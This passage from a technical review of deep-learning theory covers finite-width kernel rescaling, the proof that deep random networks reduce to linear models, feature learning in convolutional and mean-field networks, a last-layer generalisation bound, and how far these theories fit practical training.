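| Error-function units, up to five layers of 250, ten outputs | 500 Fashion-MNIST images, all ten classes | Within 5% |
| Error-function units, many layers, α = 2.5 | Gaussian inputs | Off by up to 5–8% |

On Gaussian inputs the mismatch grows gradually with depth. On CIFAR10 the theory failed differently, in networks of rectified linear units with at least six hidden layers, at α = 2.5 and a low temperature. The training and test errors stayed on a plateau, for millions of steps with some algorithms, and then dropped suddenly. The theory matched the plateau but not the lower errors that followed. Four sampling algorithms gave the same result, and the drop became more pronounced in larger networks, so a faulty sampler or small network size is unlikely to be the cause. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism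 for the drop.

### Reduction to a linear model

A stronger result holds for Gaussian inputs. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (*Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, 2023) used the replica method to study a target that is itself a deep network with random weights. They conjectured that no method can learn more than a linear approximation of this target when n, d and all widths grow in proportion. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (*Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, 2025) proved this for odd, smooth activations and Gaussian weights.

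The proof removes one layer at a time. In each layer it replaces the activation by a linear function plus independent noise, as Gaussian equivalence did for random features. Let v be the variance of a unit's input and z a standard Gaussian. The layer then has

- slope ρ = E[σ′(√v z)],
- output variance v′ = E[σ(√v z)²],
- noise variance v′ − ρ²v,

and v′ becomes the input variance of the next layer. After the last step the labels come from a linear teacher with slope η, the product of all the slopes, and noise of variance γ, which adds up the noise of each layer after the later layers have rescaled it.

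For the activation sin(z), 15% of the target's variance acts as noise with one hidden layer. The share rises to 17.5% with two hidden layers, where η² = 0.239 and γ = 0.051. If the labels contain no further noise, ridge regression reaches the Bayes-optimal error with penalty γ/η², which is 0.21 for two layers.

Camilli and colleagues bound the difference between the deep and linear problems at finite size. The bound on the difference in information per example goes to zero if n grows more slowly than d^(3/2). The theorem compares the lowest possible errors on the two problems, each with its own labels, so it does not cover a linear student trained on the deep teacher's labels. The conjecture of Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala covers that case too.

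The theorem is consistent with the kernel results, because with independent Gaussian inputs a fixed kernel can learn only linear functions from order d examples. Images vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and a kernel can learn nonlinear functions of those directions from far fewer examples. The networks in the image tests were therefore not restricted to linear functions, even though their kernels were only rescaled.

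### What restores feature learning

The rescaling by a single number depends on the architecture. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (2024) distinguishes two richer cases. With several outputs, a matrix takes the place of the number and couples the outputs. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, the data change each local part of the kernel separately. With one hidden layer and p positions, the kernel becomes

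(1/p) Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ,

where Kᵢⱼ compares the patch at position i of one image with the patch at position j of the other. At infinite width qᵢⱼ is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise. At finite width the data can give more weight to informative positions and to relations between positions, which changes the mean prediction as well as the variance.

Baglioni and colleagues extended this to deep convolutional networks and tested it on pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, with 500 training images. The theory reproduced much of the change that finite width causes in the mean prediction for individual images. Networks with fewer channels, which have stronger finite-width effects, had lower training errors but higher test errors, so an adapted kernel can generalise worse than a fixed one.

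Smaller output weights also restore feature learning. Mean-field scaling divides the output by an additional factor of order √k, so the hidden layers must change substantially before the output can match the labels. Baglioni and colleagues found that this scaling considerably lowered the test error of a network with four hidden layers trained on 1,000 images of cars and planes. The last hidden layer responded similarly to images of the same class and differently to images of different classes, which is a clear sign that it had learned features. The single-number theory still predicted the test error well. Most of the improvement came from lower variance, and the mean prediction was about as accurate as with standard scaling. Learned features in a hidden layer are therefore weak evidence that the features improved the mean prediction.

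Other theories follow the whole n × n kernel matrix of each layer as it adapts to the labels. They can describe more specific features but require solving far more equations. In 2023, Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel applied this approach to grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They described grokking as a first-order phase transition in two-layer networks that learn a cubic polynomial or addition modulo a prime. Beyond the transition, the network's internal representations of the teacher differ sharply from those before it. The theory describes networks in equilibrium, so it does not predict how long training takes to reach equilibrium.

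A third way to restore feature learning is more data, since fully connected networks can specialise once n grows like d².

### A bound that depends only on the last layer

Ariosto, Pacelli and colleagues (2022), in *Universal mean field upper bound for the generalisation gap*, used the replica method to propose a bound for deep networks of any architecture. Let p be the width of the last hidden layer and T the mean squared label. For large p and much larger n, they claim that

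(test error − training error)/T ≤ 2p/n.

Freezing all layers except the last turns training into ridge regression on p features. If ε is the error that remains with unlimited data, then without a ridge penalty the test error is ε/(1 − p/n) and the training error is ε(1 − p/n), a difference of about 2εp/n. Since ε cannot exceed T, the bound follows, and the total number of weights does not appear in it.

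The argument is weakest in the step from frozen to trained layers, because the replica formula averages over training sets for fixed features, whereas a trained network's features depend on its training set. Networks with enough weights can fit random labels exactly, and their test error is then at least T. For p = 512 and n = 50,000, the bound would limit the gap to 2% of T, but a network that fits random labels would have a gap of at least 100% of T. The inequality therefore cannot hold for every target and every trained network at realistic sizes.

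The bound often did hold in the experiments. Ariosto and colleagues trained small networks with 50 inputs and one or two hidden layers on linear, quadratic and network teachers. The gap fell below the bound once n exceeded roughly 10,000, a threshold the theory does not predict. They also trained three large image networks, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG-11, to output the value of an MNIST digit as a number. All three satisfied the bound, and their gaps shrank faster than 1/n. MNIST is an easy test, though, because a network with a low test error necessarily has a small gap.

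### Comparison with deep networks in practice

**Structured data.** The kernel-rescaling theory applies directly to real data, because its formulas take the training images and labels as input. But the tests used at most a few thousand images, and computing the expected error on new images requires their labels. The proof of the reduction to linear models still assumes independent Gaussian inputs.

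**Stochastic gradient descent and early stopping.** The posterior describes noisy training that has run to equilibrium, not a single run stopped early. Baglioni and colleagues (2024) mention an empirical relation between temperature and stopping time, but give no formula for the best stopping time. In 2025 Yehonatan Avidan, Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky solved a model of gradient descent with added noise in infinitely wide networks. In this model, the loss first falls quickly, and then the network drifts slowly through the solutions towards the posterior. The theory gives the network's prediction at every time, so it covers early stopping. The added noise is the same in every direction, unlike the noise from random batches of examples. Also in 2025, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan solved one-pass stochastic gradient descent for deep linear networks.

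**Skip connections and normalisation.** A skip connection passes a layer's input directly to a later layer, and normalisation rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size. Greg Yang showed in 2019 that networks with both, and with attention, have an infinite-width kernel limit. Researchers have solved some finite-width models with skip connections, including the narrow denoising autoencoder described earlier, and Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory covers deep linear networks with skip connections. None of the finite-width theories above includes normalisation. Baglioni and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other architectures with a well-defined infinite-width limit, but they have tested only fully connected and convolutional networks.

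**Several training stages.** In 2025, Alessandro Ingrosso, Rosalba Pacelli and others solved a model of transfer learning in which a network with one hidden layer learns a source task and then a target task. If the tasks are related closely enough, learning the first can help with the second when the network's width is finite and proportional to the number of examples, but not in the infinite-width limit. Haozhe Shan, Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky (2026) studied longer sequences of tasks in deep networks and related forgetting to the similarity of the tasks' features and rules. Both models include only supervised tasks, so they do not cover the change of objective when language models go from pretraining on text to reinforcement learning.
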